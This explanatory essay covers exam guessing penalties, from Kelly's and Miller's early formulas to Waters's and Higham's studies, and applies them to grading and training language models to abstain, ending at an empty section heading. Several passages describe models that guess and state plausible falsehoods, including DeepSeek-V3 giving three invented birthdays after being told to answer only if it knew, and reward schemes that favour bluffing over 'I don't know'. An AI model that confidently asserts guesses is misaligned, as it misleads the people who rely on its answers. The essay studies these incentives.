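# Exam guessing penalties and the rewarding of abstention in language models

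## Exams, benchmarks and training rewards as ways of grading a guess

A guessing penalty is a deduction of marks for a wrong answer on an exam, usually just large enough that guessing at random gains nothing on average. Examiners have used such penalties, and argued about them, since around the First World War. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now also have to decide how many points a model should get for answering correctly, answering wrongly or declining to answer.

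An exam question asks for the capital of Pennsylvania and offers Allentown, Harrisburg, Philadelphia and Pittsburgh. A student rules out Allentown and Pittsburgh but cannot choose between Philadelphia and Harrisburg, the correct answer. A language model can be in a similar position, answering Harrisburg on about half of repeated tries and Philadelphia on the rest. Both have partial knowledge, which makes some answers more likely than others without settling which is right. Whether either should answer or abstain depends on the scoring.

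| Response | Number-right scoring | Penalty of 1/3 | Penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harrisburg (right) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Philadelphia (wrong) | 0 | −1/3 | −1 |
| Blank, or "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *Average from picking between the two cities* | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0 |
| *Average from picking blindly among all four* | 1/4 | 0 | −1/2 |

Number-right scoring counts correct answers and gives zero for both errors and blanks. When the test-taker is a model, the percentage it gets right is called accuracy. Formula scoring computes R − W/(k − 1), where R is the number of right answers, W the number of wrong ones and k the number of options per question. With four options, this gives the penalty of 1/3 of a point per error. Abstention, which exam researchers usually call omission, earns zero in all three columns.

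Number-right scoring doesn't penalize wrong answers, so even a student guessing blindly loses nothing by answering. A penalty of one-third of a point per error reduces the blind guesser's average gain to zero, but a student with a 50% chance of being right still gains a third of a point on average and should answer. If the penalty is a full point, that student's average score is the same whether they answer or abstain. The larger the penalty, the more confident a test-taker must be for answering to raise their average score.

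This arithmetic assumes that the student's 50% confidence is accurate. A student is calibrated when their confidence matches their results, so that roughly half of the answers they feel 50% sure about are right. An overconfident student who is right on only a fifth of those answers would lose marks by answering, even under the milder penalty. Willingness to answer is separate from calibration, since two students with the same knowledge and equally good calibration can answer different numbers of questions because one of them dislikes taking risks.

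### Two settings in which developers grade a model

A benchmark is an exam for models. It consists of a fixed set of questions, an answer key and a rule for scoring responses. Developers and customers compare models by these scores, so the scoring rule affects which model they prefer. A training reward is a number that a grader assigns to a response during training. The training procedure uses this number to change the model, whereas a benchmark leaves the model unchanged.

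OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), an article for general readers, reports results for two of the company's models from that year whose ranking depends on the scoring rule. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% of the questions correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. Coverage, the share of questions a model answers at all, was therefore 48% for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 99% for o4-mini. Of the questions it answered, gpt-5-thinking-mini got about 46% right, against 24% for o4-mini. Accuracy over all questions puts o4-mini two percentage points ahead, but deducting a twentieth of a point for each error would reverse the order.

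Many of those wrong answers are hallucinations, plausible falsehoods that a language model states as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the research paper behind OpenAI's article, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for Kalai's birthday. They told it to reply only if it knew, which is like allowing a student to leave an exam question blank. The model answered all three times they asked, giving 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai was born in the autumn.

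Errors of this kind start in pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. Developers train the model on a huge body of text to predict each next word from the words before it. The text doesn't label statements as true or false. Spelling follows regular patterns, so a large model learns it almost perfectly, but no pattern connects a person to a birthday. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model fitted to such text will produce some errors even if the text contains none. They predict that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the pretrained model will get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

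In post-training, developers turn the pretrained model into a usable assistant and often try to reduce its hallucinations. Much of post-training uses reinforcement learning. The model produces responses to a question, a grader gives each response a reward, and training then makes the kinds of response that earned more reward more probable. If the question has a definite answer, the grader can be a simple program that checks the response against an answer key. A request for advice or a poem has no answer key, so developers often use a reward model, a second model trained to predict how much people would like a response. They usually train it on people's choices between pairs of responses.

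A student reads about a guessing penalty in the instructions and decides how to respond, whereas a training reward directly changes what a model will do next time. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, "I don't know" always gets 0 and a guess sometimes gets 1, so over many rounds training favors guessing, whether or not anyone intended that. In the talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, about his work with Kalai, Vempala argues that this kind of post-training destroys a model's calibration.

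Benchmarks affect model behavior less directly. OpenAI acknowledges in its article that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. It objects that developers build models to do well on evaluations, and that most evaluations reward guessing, as Kalai and colleagues also argue.

Partial knowledge makes grading hard in both settings. OpenAI's article gives the example of a question in Māori. A small model that knows no Māori can simply decline to answer, while a model that knows some has to determine how confident it should be.

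### The first corrections for guessing

*The Kansas silent reading test* (Kelly, 1915) brought multiple-choice questions to American schools. Frederick Kelly, who had written his dissertation on the unreliability of teachers' marks, wanted a test that took less time to give and score. *The History of Educational Measurement* (Clauser, Clauser and Clauser, 2025) reproduces two of his items and describes them as among the first multiple-choice questions ever published. One told children to think about the peel of apples and oranges and draw a line around the name of the fruit with the thinner peel. A child who had never seen an orange could guess and have an even chance of being right.

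The multiple-choice format spread by way of the army. In 1917 a committee of American psychologists needed an intelligence test for examining recruits in groups, and modeled one on the unpublished work of Arthur Otis, a Stanford graduate student. Most parts of their test, the Army Alpha, were multiple-choice. The army's testing program reported examining 1,726,966 men. Schools quickly followed. Clauser and colleagues count more than 40 published group intelligence tests by 1922, and more than three million pupils tested in the 1922–23 school year.

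Deductions for wrong answers were already in use during the First World War. The US Army's Devens literacy test, described in Slate (2013), asked recruits yes-or-no questions such as "Do serpents make oblong echoes?" The score was the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones. Men who scored below 6 were classed as illiterate, and a score of 36 to 42 indicated college level. Without the subtraction, a recruit who answered all 42 questions at random would have scored about 21, enough for the grammar-school band.

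In *Formulas for Scoring Tests*, a University of Oklahoma paper that postdates the Otis scale of 1920, Miller complained that scorers universally subtracted wrong answers from right ones on true-false tests, but nearly all of them just counted the right answers when questions had more than two options. He calculated that a man who marked answers at random on the three multiple-choice parts of the Army Alpha could expect about 25 points, the minimum for the army's grade of C−. On the Otis scale, random marking earned 32 points, equivalent to a mental age of 8.6 years. Miller checked such figures by shuffling numbered cards and marking the tests in the order he drew them.

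His remedy was a general formula, S = (S₁ − U) − nW/(n − 1), in which S₁ is the maximum score, U the number of unmarked questions, W the number of wrong answers and n the number of options. S₁ − U equals the number of right answers, R, plus the number of wrong ones, so the formula reduces to R − W/(n − 1), the rule still in use. He applied it to a man who marks 36 of the 40 four-option questions in one part of the Army Alpha and gets 27 wrong. The formula gives him 0 points instead of the 9 he got under the official method.

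Frary explains in a 1988 teaching text, *NCME Instructional Module on Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, that the rule's inventors assumed a test-taker either knows an answer or guesses at random among all the options. On a test with five options per question, a student might get 25 answers right and 12 wrong, and leave 13 blank. Under the inventors' assumption, the 12 wrong answers imply 15 random guesses, three of which were right, so the scorer subtracts three points and records 22.

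Frary also describes the complaints that made such a rule welcome. Many educators thought marks gained by guessing were undeserved, and multiple-choice scores looked too high compared with scores on similar short-answer tests. The deduction lowered the multiple-choice scores, so it became known as the "correction for guessing". Frary rightly calls this name a severe misnomer. The rule assumes that students either know the answer or guess at random, but a half-informed student choosing between Harrisburg and Philadelphia does neither, and still gains a third of a point on average after the "correction".

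The formula does not always change the result an examiner is looking for. Miller accepted that it would leave the ranking of candidates on a single test much the same. Frary states that if nobody leaves a blank, formula scores are the number-right scores on a different scale, so every candidate keeps the same rank. The deduction can reorder candidates only if some of them abstain more than others. Likewise, a penalty cannot change the order of two models that answer every question.

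By the Second World War the army had extended the deduction to questions with more options. The War Department's *Manual for the General Classification Tests* (1941) included a table for dividing the number of wrong answers by three, which gives the deduction that the formula prescribes for four options. Studies of right-minus-wrong scoring had mixed results. According to *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early handbook, two pairs of investigators found these scores less reliable, meaning less consistent, than a plain count of right answers. Another investigator, Wood, found them more valid, meaning better at measuring what the test was for, in four out of five longer examinations.

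Miller also saw that the method does not work for questions that offer no options. An examinee asked for the capital of Pennsylvania may be choosing between two names, or ten, or 48, and a grader cannot tell which from the finished paper. He thought counting the right answers was the only practical way to score such questions. Many of the questions people put to language models are also open-ended, so there is no k to put into the formula.

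Adding an exam-style correction for guessing would not do much to reduce hallucinations. A blind guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so a penalty of 1/364 of a point for a wrong answer cancels the average gain from guessing. A penalty that small would hardly deter anyone. Examiners designed the correction to remove marks gained by luck. A developer who wants fewer hallucinations is trying to discourage false statements, and has to choose the size of the penalty on other grounds.

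### Findings about people and findings about scoring rules

*Survey of Studies on Correction for Guessing and Guessing Instructions* (Freeman, 1952) reviewed research on the correction for guessing and listed the facts that weakened the mathematics behind it: test-takers have partial knowledge that lets them eliminate some of the options, and they differ in how willing they are to gamble. A computer program could also have partial knowledge, but willingness to gamble is a matter of temperament, and it is far from obvious whether a program has anything comparable.

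Budescu and Bar-Hillel (1993), in *To Guess or Not to Guess*, show that under the usual scoring formulas, a test-taker who wants the highest expected score never does worse by answering than by leaving a question blank. A blind guess averages zero, the same as a blank, and any real knowledge raises the average above that. The same reasoning applies to a model that maximizes its expected score.

*Prospect Theory Analysis of Guessing in Multiple Choice Tests*, a paper from Yoella Bereby-Meyer's laboratory at Ben-Gurion University, examines how the framing of a scoring rule affects the tendency to guess. Prospect theory is a psychological account of how people weigh gains against losses, including how they can respond differently to the same payoffs when the description changes. In three experiments, participants imagined taking a test and stated how certain they would need to be before answering.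 Reframing the rule does not change the expected scores, so any effect it has must come from how people respond to the description.

Anyone applying a century of exam research to language models has to separate the findings that depend on human psychology from those that follow from the scoring rule and so apply to any test-taker. The distinction is not always clear. A purely arithmetical result describes only what a score-maximizer would do, and a model may fall short of that, for instance because it misjudges its own chances or hasn't been told the rule. Models also learn from text that people wrote, and often from people's preferences, so they may have picked up some human habits of bluffing or holding back, which experiments on models would have to test.

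## How the size of a penalty decides when a guess pays

The correction for guessing, R − W/(k − 1), began as an estimate of how many answers a candidate knew. It also penalizes errors, and the size of the penalty determines how confident a candidate must be before answering raises their expected score, which is their average score if they could take the same gamble many times.

### Estimating how many answers a candidate knew

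Suppose a candidate knows the answers to K questions, guesses blindly on G others and leaves the rest blank. With k options per question and average luck, G/k of the guesses are right and G(k − 1)/k are wrong. For every k − 1 wrong answers there is therefore one lucky right answer, which makes W/(k − 1) lucky answers in all. Subtracting them from R leaves the number the candidate knew:

K = R − W/(k − 1)

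For the student in Frary's example, with 25 right answers and 12 wrong ones on five-option questions, this gives 25 − 12/4, or 22.

In *A Logical Analysis of Guessing*, a report for the US Air Force, Massengill and Shuford (1966) worked out that this estimate is correct only when every guess is a blind one among all the options, the candidate has exactly average luck, and the candidate is not convinced of any wrong answer. They considered such cases very rare.

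Luck alone can move a score by several points. A student who knows 22 answers and guesses blindly on 15 more has about a 1 in 16 chance of getting six or more of the guesses right. With six correct guesses, the student has 28 right and 9 wrong, for a score of 25.75 under the formula.

Partial knowledge causes a more systematic error. Frary describes a student who doesn't know the answer to any of 15 four-option questions but can rule out one option on each. If the student guesses among the remaining three, they can expect 5 right answers and 10 wrong ones, for a score of 5 − 10/3, or 1⅔ points. The formula is supposed to recover the number of answers known, which here is zero. An equally informed student who left all 15 blank would score zero. According to Frary, examiners commonly told students for years not to guess if they were unsure. The psychometrician Frederick Davis objected in 1967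 that students who ignored this instruction were likely to outscore equally able students who followed it.

### The confidence needed to answer

Let p be the probability that an answer is right. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points, the error penalty. Answering then earns p − (1 − p)L on average. This is more than zero when

p > L/(1 + L)

The right-hand side is the correctness threshold, t. Above it, answering beats abstaining, and below it, abstaining is better.

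| Error penalty L | Threshold t | Average score at p = 50% | Average score at p = 80% | Average score at p = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 1/4 | 20% | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| 1/3 | 25% | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 75% | −1 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 90% | −4 | −1 | 0.50 |

The exam formula gives a penalty of 1/4 for questions with five options and 1/3 for those with four. The US Army used a penalty of 1, the right-minus-wrong rule, on its yes-or-no literacy test. The two largest penalties come from work on language models and correspond to thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9. Evaluations use these thresholds, according to *Answer or Abstain* (Jiang, 2026), a mathematical study of such scoring.

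An examiner who starts from a threshold can find the penalty by rearranging the formula: L = t/(1 − t). The penalty rises steeply as the threshold approaches 100%, from 9 points at 90% to 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%. The conversion is easy to get wrong. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), which tests open language models on stated scoring rules, corrects a 2025 preprint's instruction, which paired a 75% threshold with a penalty of 2. A penalty of 2 makes answering worthwhile from 67%.

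Putting the exam penalty, L = 1/(k − 1), into the threshold formula gives t = 1/k. A candidate's probabilities for the k options must add up to 1, so the option they think most likely must have a probability of at least 1/k. Their best answer therefore always meets the threshold, however little they know. This explains the result in *To Guess or Not to Guess* that a candidate who wants the highest expected score never does worse by answering. Frary's student has a one-in-three chance on each question, above the threshold of one in four, and so gains on average a ninth of a point per guess, or 1⅔ points over 15 questions.

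For a three-option question, Massengill and Shuford plotted every possible division of a candidate's confidence as a point in a triangle and marked the best response at each point. Under the exam formula, skipping the question was among the best responses only at the exact center, where the candidate finds all three options equally likely and guessing is just as good.

An examiner who wants students to abstain when they have only partial knowledge needs a penalty larger than the usual 1/3. On a four-option question, a penalty of 1/2 makes a guess among three remaining options neutral, and a penalty of 1 does the same for a guess between two. With a penalty of 1/3, a well-calibrated test-taker trying to maximize their score would answer every question, and the examiner would learn little more than from counting right answers. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) ranked 31 language models on multiple-choice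 benchmarks, once by number-right scoring and once with the exam penalty and permission to abstain. The two rankings were very similar, which fits this reasoning.

### Chow's rule for classifiers

Engineers faced the same choice when they designed machines to read printed characters. These machines used classifiers, programs that assign each input to one of several categories. If a letter is badly smudged, rejecting it may be better than risking a misreading. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), C. K. Chow set out when a classifier should reject an input.

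In the usual version of Chow's rule, the penalty is 0 for a correct classification, 1 for an error and c for a rejection. If the most likely category has probability p, the average penalty for answering is 1 − p, so the classifier should answer when p is greater than 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, for which the classifier should answer above 0.8. The decision is the same at 0.88 as at 0.96. A test-taker likewise needs to know only whether p is above the threshold.

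Chow's costs can be converted into exam points. Compared with a correct answer, an abstention loses 1 point and an error loses 1 + L. Dividing both by 1 + L gives an error a cost of 1 and an abstention a cost of 1/(1 + L), which equals 1 − t. Chow's c is therefore 1 − t, as Jiang points out, and answering when confidence is above 1 − c is the same as answering when it is above t. A rejection cost of 0.2 corresponds to an exam penalty of 4 points.

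*Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (Hellman and Raviv, 1970) describes the tradeoff that gave Chow's paper its title. Raising the threshold reduces the rate of errors but increases the rate of rejections, and the best threshold depends on how bad an error is compared with a rejection. A language model with a higher threshold makes fewer false statements but also answers fewer questions, and some of the answers it withholds would have been right.

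*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) notes that Chow's rule is optimal for a classifier that has the true probabilities. In practice a classifier has to estimate them from examples. Jiang studies how much abstaining can help when it does, for questions with two possible answers. Up to a threshold of 50%, abstaining doesn't help in the worst case. Above 50% it can help, but how much depends on what the classifier is trying to learn. At a threshold of 90%, abstaining can cut the average shortfall from a perfect score by at most a factor of five.

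If the task is to find an unknown cutoff on a line, with "no" on one side and "yes" on the other, the only doubtful region lies between the last known "no" and the first known "yes". The program can abstain there and answer everywhere else, and Jiang finds that the benefit of abstaining grows roughly in proportion to 1 + L. If the "yes" answers instead occupy an unknown interval, the benefit stays about the same however large the penalty, once there are enough examples. A short interval that none of the examples hit could be almost anywhere, so the right threshold is of limited use to a program that can't tell which of its answers are doubtful and would have to abstain nearly everywhere to be safe.

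### Penalties and abstention rewards as one rule

An examiner can also score wrong answers as zero and give credit for a blank. The penalty rule gives 1 for a correct answer, −L for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. Adding L to each score gives 1 + L, 0 and L, and dividing by 1 + L gives 1, 0 and L/(1 + L), which is t. A penalty of L is therefore the same rule as an abstention reward of t, on a different scale.

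For a threshold of 75%, four versions of the rule look like this:

| Version | Correct | Wrong | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error penalty | 1 | −3 | 0 |
| Abstention reward | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Penalty rule multiplied by 1 − t | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0 |
| Chow's costs, written as losses | 0 | −1 | −0.25 |

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses the version in the third row to evaluate models and to train some of them. In general, if a correct answer earns C points, a wrong one E and an abstention A, the threshold is (A − E)/(C − E). Adding the same number to all three scores, or multiplying them by the same positive number, leaves the threshold unchanged, but changing only one of them moves it. For example, an examiner who kept the penalty of 3 but gave 0.75 for a blank would raise the threshold from 75% to almost 94%.

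Massengill and Shuford used the same rescaling in 1966 to put several exam rules into one family. In this family, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and a skipped question q. Number-right scoring has q = 0 and the exam formula has q = 1/k. They also considered rules with q above 1/2, under which skipping is the best choice for a range of partial knowledge.

The equivalence also holds for total scores. Frary's student, who left 13 questions blank, scores 22 under the penalty rule and 25 + 13/5, or 27.6, with a credit of 1/5 for each blank. A second student who guessed more freely, with 27 right, 23 wrong and no blanks, would score 21.25 under the penalty and 27 with the credit. The first student scores higher under both rules, whereas number-right scoring puts the second student first.

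This holds for a test-taker who maximizes expected score. Only experiments can show whether people respond to losing points in the same way as they do to missing out on a bonus.

### Questions without a list of options

The exam penalty for a wrong answer is 1/3 of a point with four options, 1/99 with a hundred and 1/999 with a thousand. As the penalty shrinks, the chance of being right above which a guess gains points on average falls from 25% to 1% to 0.1%. An open-ended question such as "Who designed this bridge?" has an enormous number of possible answers, so the penalty is close to zero. A model whose best answer has a 10% chance of being right would still gain on average by giving it, and over many such questions would make about nine false statements for every true one.

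Massengill and Shuford argued that students can guess on fill-in-the-blank tests, contrary to a common belief. They observed that a student who thinks of two possible answers has in effect written a multiple-choice question whose three options are the two answers and "something else". Even if a grader could see the student's list of options, using its length as k would be perverse, because a student who had narrowed the question down to two answers would lose half a point for an error, while one still considering 20 would lose only a twentieth.

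The penalty for a wrong answer to an open-ended question has to be based on how much the error harms the person who relies on it. Suppose a correct answer saves a user 10 minutes, a wrong one wastes 30, and "I don't know" does neither. An error does three times as much harm as a correct answer does good, so L = 3 and the model should answer when it is more than 75% likely to be right. If a wrong answer wastes 90 minutes, L = 9 and the threshold is 90%.

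Any choice of penalty size is a judgment about a particular use. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced the SimpleQA benchmark, suggests averaging scores with a penalty for each error, but acknowledges that the size of the penalty would be somewhat arbitrary.

The size of the penalty can determine whether a model looks useful. On SimpleQA, a penalty of 1/4 per wrong answer would give OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini 15.5 points per hundred questions and its older o4-mini 5.25. With a penalty of 1, they would score −4 and −51, both below the 0 that a program would get by replying "I don't know" to every question.

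A single penalty also can't suit every user of the same model, since an error that is harmless in a pub quiz may be serious in a legal brief. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* addresses this by giving the model a required threshold with each question.

### Why misinformation escapes the rule

In the exam literature, misinformation is a false belief that a candidate holds with confidence. Suppose a student is 95% sure that the capital of Pennsylvania is Philadelphia. With a penalty of 3, the student expects to gain 0.8 of a point by answering, but loses 3 because the capital is Harrisburg. Only a penalty above 19 would make the student leave the question blank, and it would also make everyone who was 95% sure of Harrisburg leave it blank. A student who is completely certain would answer whatever the penalty, because they expect a full point.

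Frary (1980), in *The effect of misinformation, partial information, and guessing*, compared six ways of answering and scoring multiple-choice questions and showed that misinformation always leads to a lower expected score than complete ignorance. But misinformed students lose points only after they answer, and they have no reason to expect the loss.

The formula also misestimates knowledge when a student is misinformed. A student might know 25 answers, be falsely sure of 12 others and leave the remaining 13 blank. This student has made no guesses, but the answer sheet looks exactly like the one in Frary's example, so the scorer deducts three points for lucky guesses that never happened. If the student had been too timid to answer those 12, the score would have been 25. In his later teaching text, Frary counts this advantage for reticent students as a defect of formula scoring because it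 disadvantages students who follow the instructions.

The same limit applies to models. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* says that the scoring rule provides an incentive but doesn't ensure that the model knows its true probability of success. Repeated grading can expose general overconfidence. If only 60% of the answers a model gives with 95% confidence are right, it loses an average of 0.6 points per answer under a penalty of 3, and a model that learned from those results could become more cautious about all answers of that kind. It would then withhold true answers along with false ones, because no threshold can separate answers held with equal confidence.

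## Why test-takers leave blank the questions they should answer

Under the usual correction for guessing, a well-calibrated student who wanted the highest possible score could safely answer every question, but real students leave many blank. *A Little Bias Goes a Long Way* (Arnold, Higham and Martín-Luengo, 2013) describes an introductory psychology course whose students withheld a quarter of their answers over three exams that deducted marks for errors.

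Test-makers who use the formula typically also print instructions that discourage guessing. In *To Guess or Not to Guess*, Budescu and Bar-Hillel limit their case for always answering to rational candidates who want the highest expected score. They think it very hard to write adequate instructions for everyone else. Even the advice to answer whenever one has partial knowledge is problematic in their view, though generally beneficial. One difficulty is that partial knowledge can be wrong. A student who rules out one of four options and guesses among the other three has no chance if the discarded option was the right one. With the usual penalty of 1/3, the guess breaks even if the discarded option is wrong three times in four, which is how often an option picked at random would be wrong. A shaky elimination therefore still raises the expected score if it is more reliable than a random one,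 but a misinformed elimination can lower it.

Budescu and Bar-Hillel endorsed number-right scoring, which gives every candidate the same reason to answer every question, whatever their temperament or their skill at judging their own chances. Bar-Hillel, Budescu and Attali repeated the recommendation in *Scoring and Keying Multiple Choice Tests* (2004) and called formula scoring "irrational".

### How a good guess comes to look like a bad one

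When an error costs 1/3 of a point, a student who has correctly ruled out one of four options gains 1/9 of a point on average by guessing. Several kinds of student would see that guess differently:

| Student | How the student values the guess | Apparent average |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated, wants the highest expected score | 1/3 × 1 − 2/3 × 1/3 | +1/9 |
| Weights losses twice as heavily as gains | 1/3 × 1 − 2/3 × 2/3 | −1/9 |
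| Doesn't trust the elimination | 1/4 × 1 − 3/4 × 1/3 | 0 |
| Thinks an error costs a full point | 1/3 × 1 − 2/3 × 1 | −1/3 |

The student who weights losses twice as heavily as gains is loss-averse, and leaves the question blank despite knowing the odds exactly. Multiplying losses by λ raises the confidence needed to answer from L/(1 + L) to λL/(1 + λL), here from 25% to 40%. The same student would still guess between two options.

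Risk aversion is a dislike of uncertainty about the total score, and it can deter people from a favorable gamble even if they feel gains and losses equally. A student who guesses on 15 such questions has a 21% chance of scoring lower than by leaving them all blank, but with 100 questions that chance falls to about 3%. A risk-averse student who thinks about the whole test has less reason to avoid guessing on a long test, while a student who weighs each loss separately will still leave all 100 blank.

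Caution can also be sensible when a student wants to pass rather than to get the highest score on average. A student who is exactly on the pass mark with one question left will certainly pass if they leave it blank, but has a two-thirds chance of failing if they guess.

An underconfident student who has correctly ruled out some options but doubts that judgment treats the guess as a blind one, worth nothing on average. Under the exam formula, underconfidence alone can't make a guess look worse than that, because the option a student thinks most likely always meets the threshold for answering. But when a student sees no gain in guessing, a slight dislike of losing points or an instruction not to guess is enough to make them leave the question blank.

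A student who thinks a wrong answer loses a full point has misunderstood the rule. According to Frary, surveys have confirmed that some candidates wrongly believe random guessing is likely to lower their scores. Others may take "do not guess" to mean that they should answer only when they are certain. Frary also points out that a penalty can use up time, because some students agonize over whether they know enough to guess and never reach questions at the end that they could have answered.

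Studies have found mixed evidence that temperament explains omissions. *The effect of test instruction and risk taking tendency on psychometric properties* (Çoban and Demirtaşlı, 2017) cites two studies from 2010. In one, by Espinosa and Gardeazabal, more risk-averse people omitted more of the questions they didn't know. The other, by Kubinger and Wolfsbauer, found no significant relationship. In Çoban and Demirtaşlı's own study of 220 students at Ankara University, risk-taking generally made no significant difference to scores. Their questionnaire asked about risks in traffic, in social life and with cigarettes, alcohol and drugs, which may have little to do with how a student feels about losing a fraction of a mark.

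### Second attempts at the blanks

How much students lose by omitting questions depends on how often their answers would have been right. The psychometrician Frederic Lord's 1975 justification of formula scoring depends on the same thing. As *A test of Frederic Lord's premise relative to formula scoring* (1988) explains, Lord showed that formula scores are more reliable than number-right scores if candidates omit only the questions on which they would otherwise guess completely at random. Candidates who meet this condition should do no better than chance if they later answer the questions they omitted.

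Several researchers had students return to the questions they had left blank and give their best guesses, which tended to raise the students' scores. Arnold and colleagues cite such studies by Sherriffs and Boomer in 1954, Slakter in 1968, Cross and Frary in 1977, and Bliss, who tested elementary school children, in 1980.

Waters (1967), in *Effects of Perceived Scoring Formula on Some Aspects of Test Performance*, gives enough detail to work out how much test-takers gain by answering the questions they would leave blank. He tested 420 US Navy flight students on 50 vocabulary questions with five options each, and printed one of six sets of scoring instructions on each booklet. When the students had finished, the examiners swapped their pencils for red ones and told them to answer every question they had omitted. Students facing the standard penalty of 1/4 point per wrong answer had left an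 average of 12.3 questions blank. They got about 3.2 of these right, or 26%, compared with the 20% expected from blind guessing. Counting those answers, including the penalty for wrong ones, would have raised their average score from 18.3 to 19.2.

In *The effect of a 'don't know' option on test scores* (1999), Muijtjens and colleagues found a similar advantage among medical students at Maastricht University. The students marked statements as true, false or "don't know", then replaced each "don't know" with true or false. On two tests, these replacements were right 4.5 and 5.9 percentage points more often than random guesses would be. Answering everything raised the average right-minus-wrong score by 2.5% on one test and 3.4% on the other, compared with a standard deviation of 11%. Students who were less willing to guess got lower scores, so a penalty could also widen the score gap between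 cautious and bolder groups.

Angoff and Schrader (1984), in *A Study of Hypothesis Basic to the Use of Rights and Formula*, reached a different conclusion, using tests that included the SAT and the GMAT, two American admissions exams. Formula scores stayed essentially the same whatever directions students received. If the penalty made students give up valuable answers, directions to answer everything should have raised those scores. Albanese reanalyzed the data and interpreted them differently, but in *A Rejoinder to Albanese, 'The Correction for Guessing'* Angoff and Schrader found serious statistical flaws in his method and stood by their conclusion.

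These results conflict less than they appear to. A comparison between groups could easily miss a gain of 0.9 points on a 50-question test, and the average loss can be small even if a few timid students lose much more. According to Frary, the evidence conflicts on how common harmful omission is, but some candidates certainly suffer from it.

### Warnings and the size of the penalty

Waters also tested larger penalties. The scores in this table follow from the averages he reports:

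| Points lost per error | Confidence needed to answer | Average blanks out of 50 | Blanks answered correctly later | Average score before filling blanks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.2 | – | 25.0 |
| 1/4 | 20% | 12.3 | 26% | 18.3 |
| 1 | 50% | 16.9 | 28% | 7.8 |
| 2 | 67% | 18.6 | 24% | −1.5 |
| 4 | 80% | 19.4 | 28% | −18.4 |

Introducing a penalty of 1/4 point added 11 blanks, although a student trying to maximize their score has no reason to leave any question blank at that level. Making the penalty 16 times larger added only seven more. With a penalty of 2 or 4 points, the students should have left far more questions blank than they did, and their average score was below the zero they would have got for a blank answer sheet. Waters could not tell whether they overestimated their chances or failed to grasp how severe the penalty was. Loss aversion alone can't explain the whole pattern,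 since it would make people too cautious at every penalty.

These students seem to have reacted mostly to the existence of a penalty. A warning in words can have a similar effect. Miller and Swineford (1952), in *Effects of Directions Regarding Guessing on Item Statistics*, gave 801 first-year students at Annapolis, the US naval academy, a 100-question vocabulary test. A third received no advice about guessing, a third were warned against it, and a third were encouraged to guess. Ten of the "words" did not exist, so any answer to those questions had to be a guess. The warning had the most direct effect on how many questions students attempted.

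Neither experiment directly compared a warning with a penalty, so they can't show which changes behavior more. Waters's results do suggest that a small penalty works largely as a warning, because the arithmetic gives no reason to omit anything. A 1968 finding by Slakter also suggests this. According to Çoban and Demirtaşlı, he found that formula scoring disadvantaged cautious people more than bold ones, and attributed this to cautious people paying more attention to the instructions. An experiment on a language model would also have to vary the wording and the penalty separately to show which one affects the model's answers.

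Frederick Davis, who had objected to blanket warnings against guessing, suggested better instructions in 1967. They told candidates to answer even when unsure, especially if they could rule out an option or had a hunch, and to omit a question only if they would be guessing wildly among all the options. Frary thought some students would need more encouragement to answer if they could rule out only one option and weren't certain about that one.

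### Bias profiles

A student can get a low formula score by knowing little or by omitting too much. In 2007 the psychologist Philip Higham introduced the bias profile to tell these causes apart. It is a graph of a student's formula score against the share of questions they omit.

Drawing the graph requires an answer to every question, including questions the student would rather leave blank. Higham had students answer everything and put each answer in one of two columns. Answers under "go for points" counted toward the score, while those under "guess" did not. This method avoids a problem in the older studies, which gave students a second chance to think about the questions they had omitted but not about the others.

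The profile depends on the penalty L, on the share of questions the student would get right if they answered everything, f, and on how well they can tell their own right answers from their wrong ones, which psychologists call resolution. If a student submits a share H of their right answers and a share F of their wrong ones, their average score per question is

f × H − L × (1 − f) × F

With perfect resolution, a student could submit every right answer and no wrong ones. Higham models ordinary students using signal detection theory. In his model, each answer feels correct to some degree, and the strength of this feeling follows two overlapping bell curves, one for right answers and another, centered lower, for wrong ones. The student submits every answer that feels correct enough to pass a cutoff. Raising the cutoff from lowest to highest traces out the whole profile.

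Suppose a test has 100 two-option questions and deducts 1 point for each wrong answer. A student would get 70 right by answering everything, and the bell curves for right and wrong answers are 1.25 standard deviations apart. This student would score 40 by answering everything, about 48 by omitting the 21 weakest answers, and about 39 by omitting half. Two students with identical knowledge and resolution can therefore score about nine points apart because one is less willing to answer.

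Students who know more should omit less. Arnold and colleagues calculate that, with the same resolution and penalty, a student who would get half the questions right should omit 50% of them, while one who would get 85% right should omit 5%.

This is compatible with Budescu and Bar-Hillel's argument that answering is never worse than omitting, because a bias profile takes the student's chosen answers as fixed. If an answer to a two-option question has only a 40% chance of being right, submitting it loses marks on average. A student who knew this would switch to the other option, which has a 60% chance. Omitting is better only for students who don't realize that their weakest answers are worse than blind guesses, and the argument doesn't cover those students.

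### Telling students how much to omit

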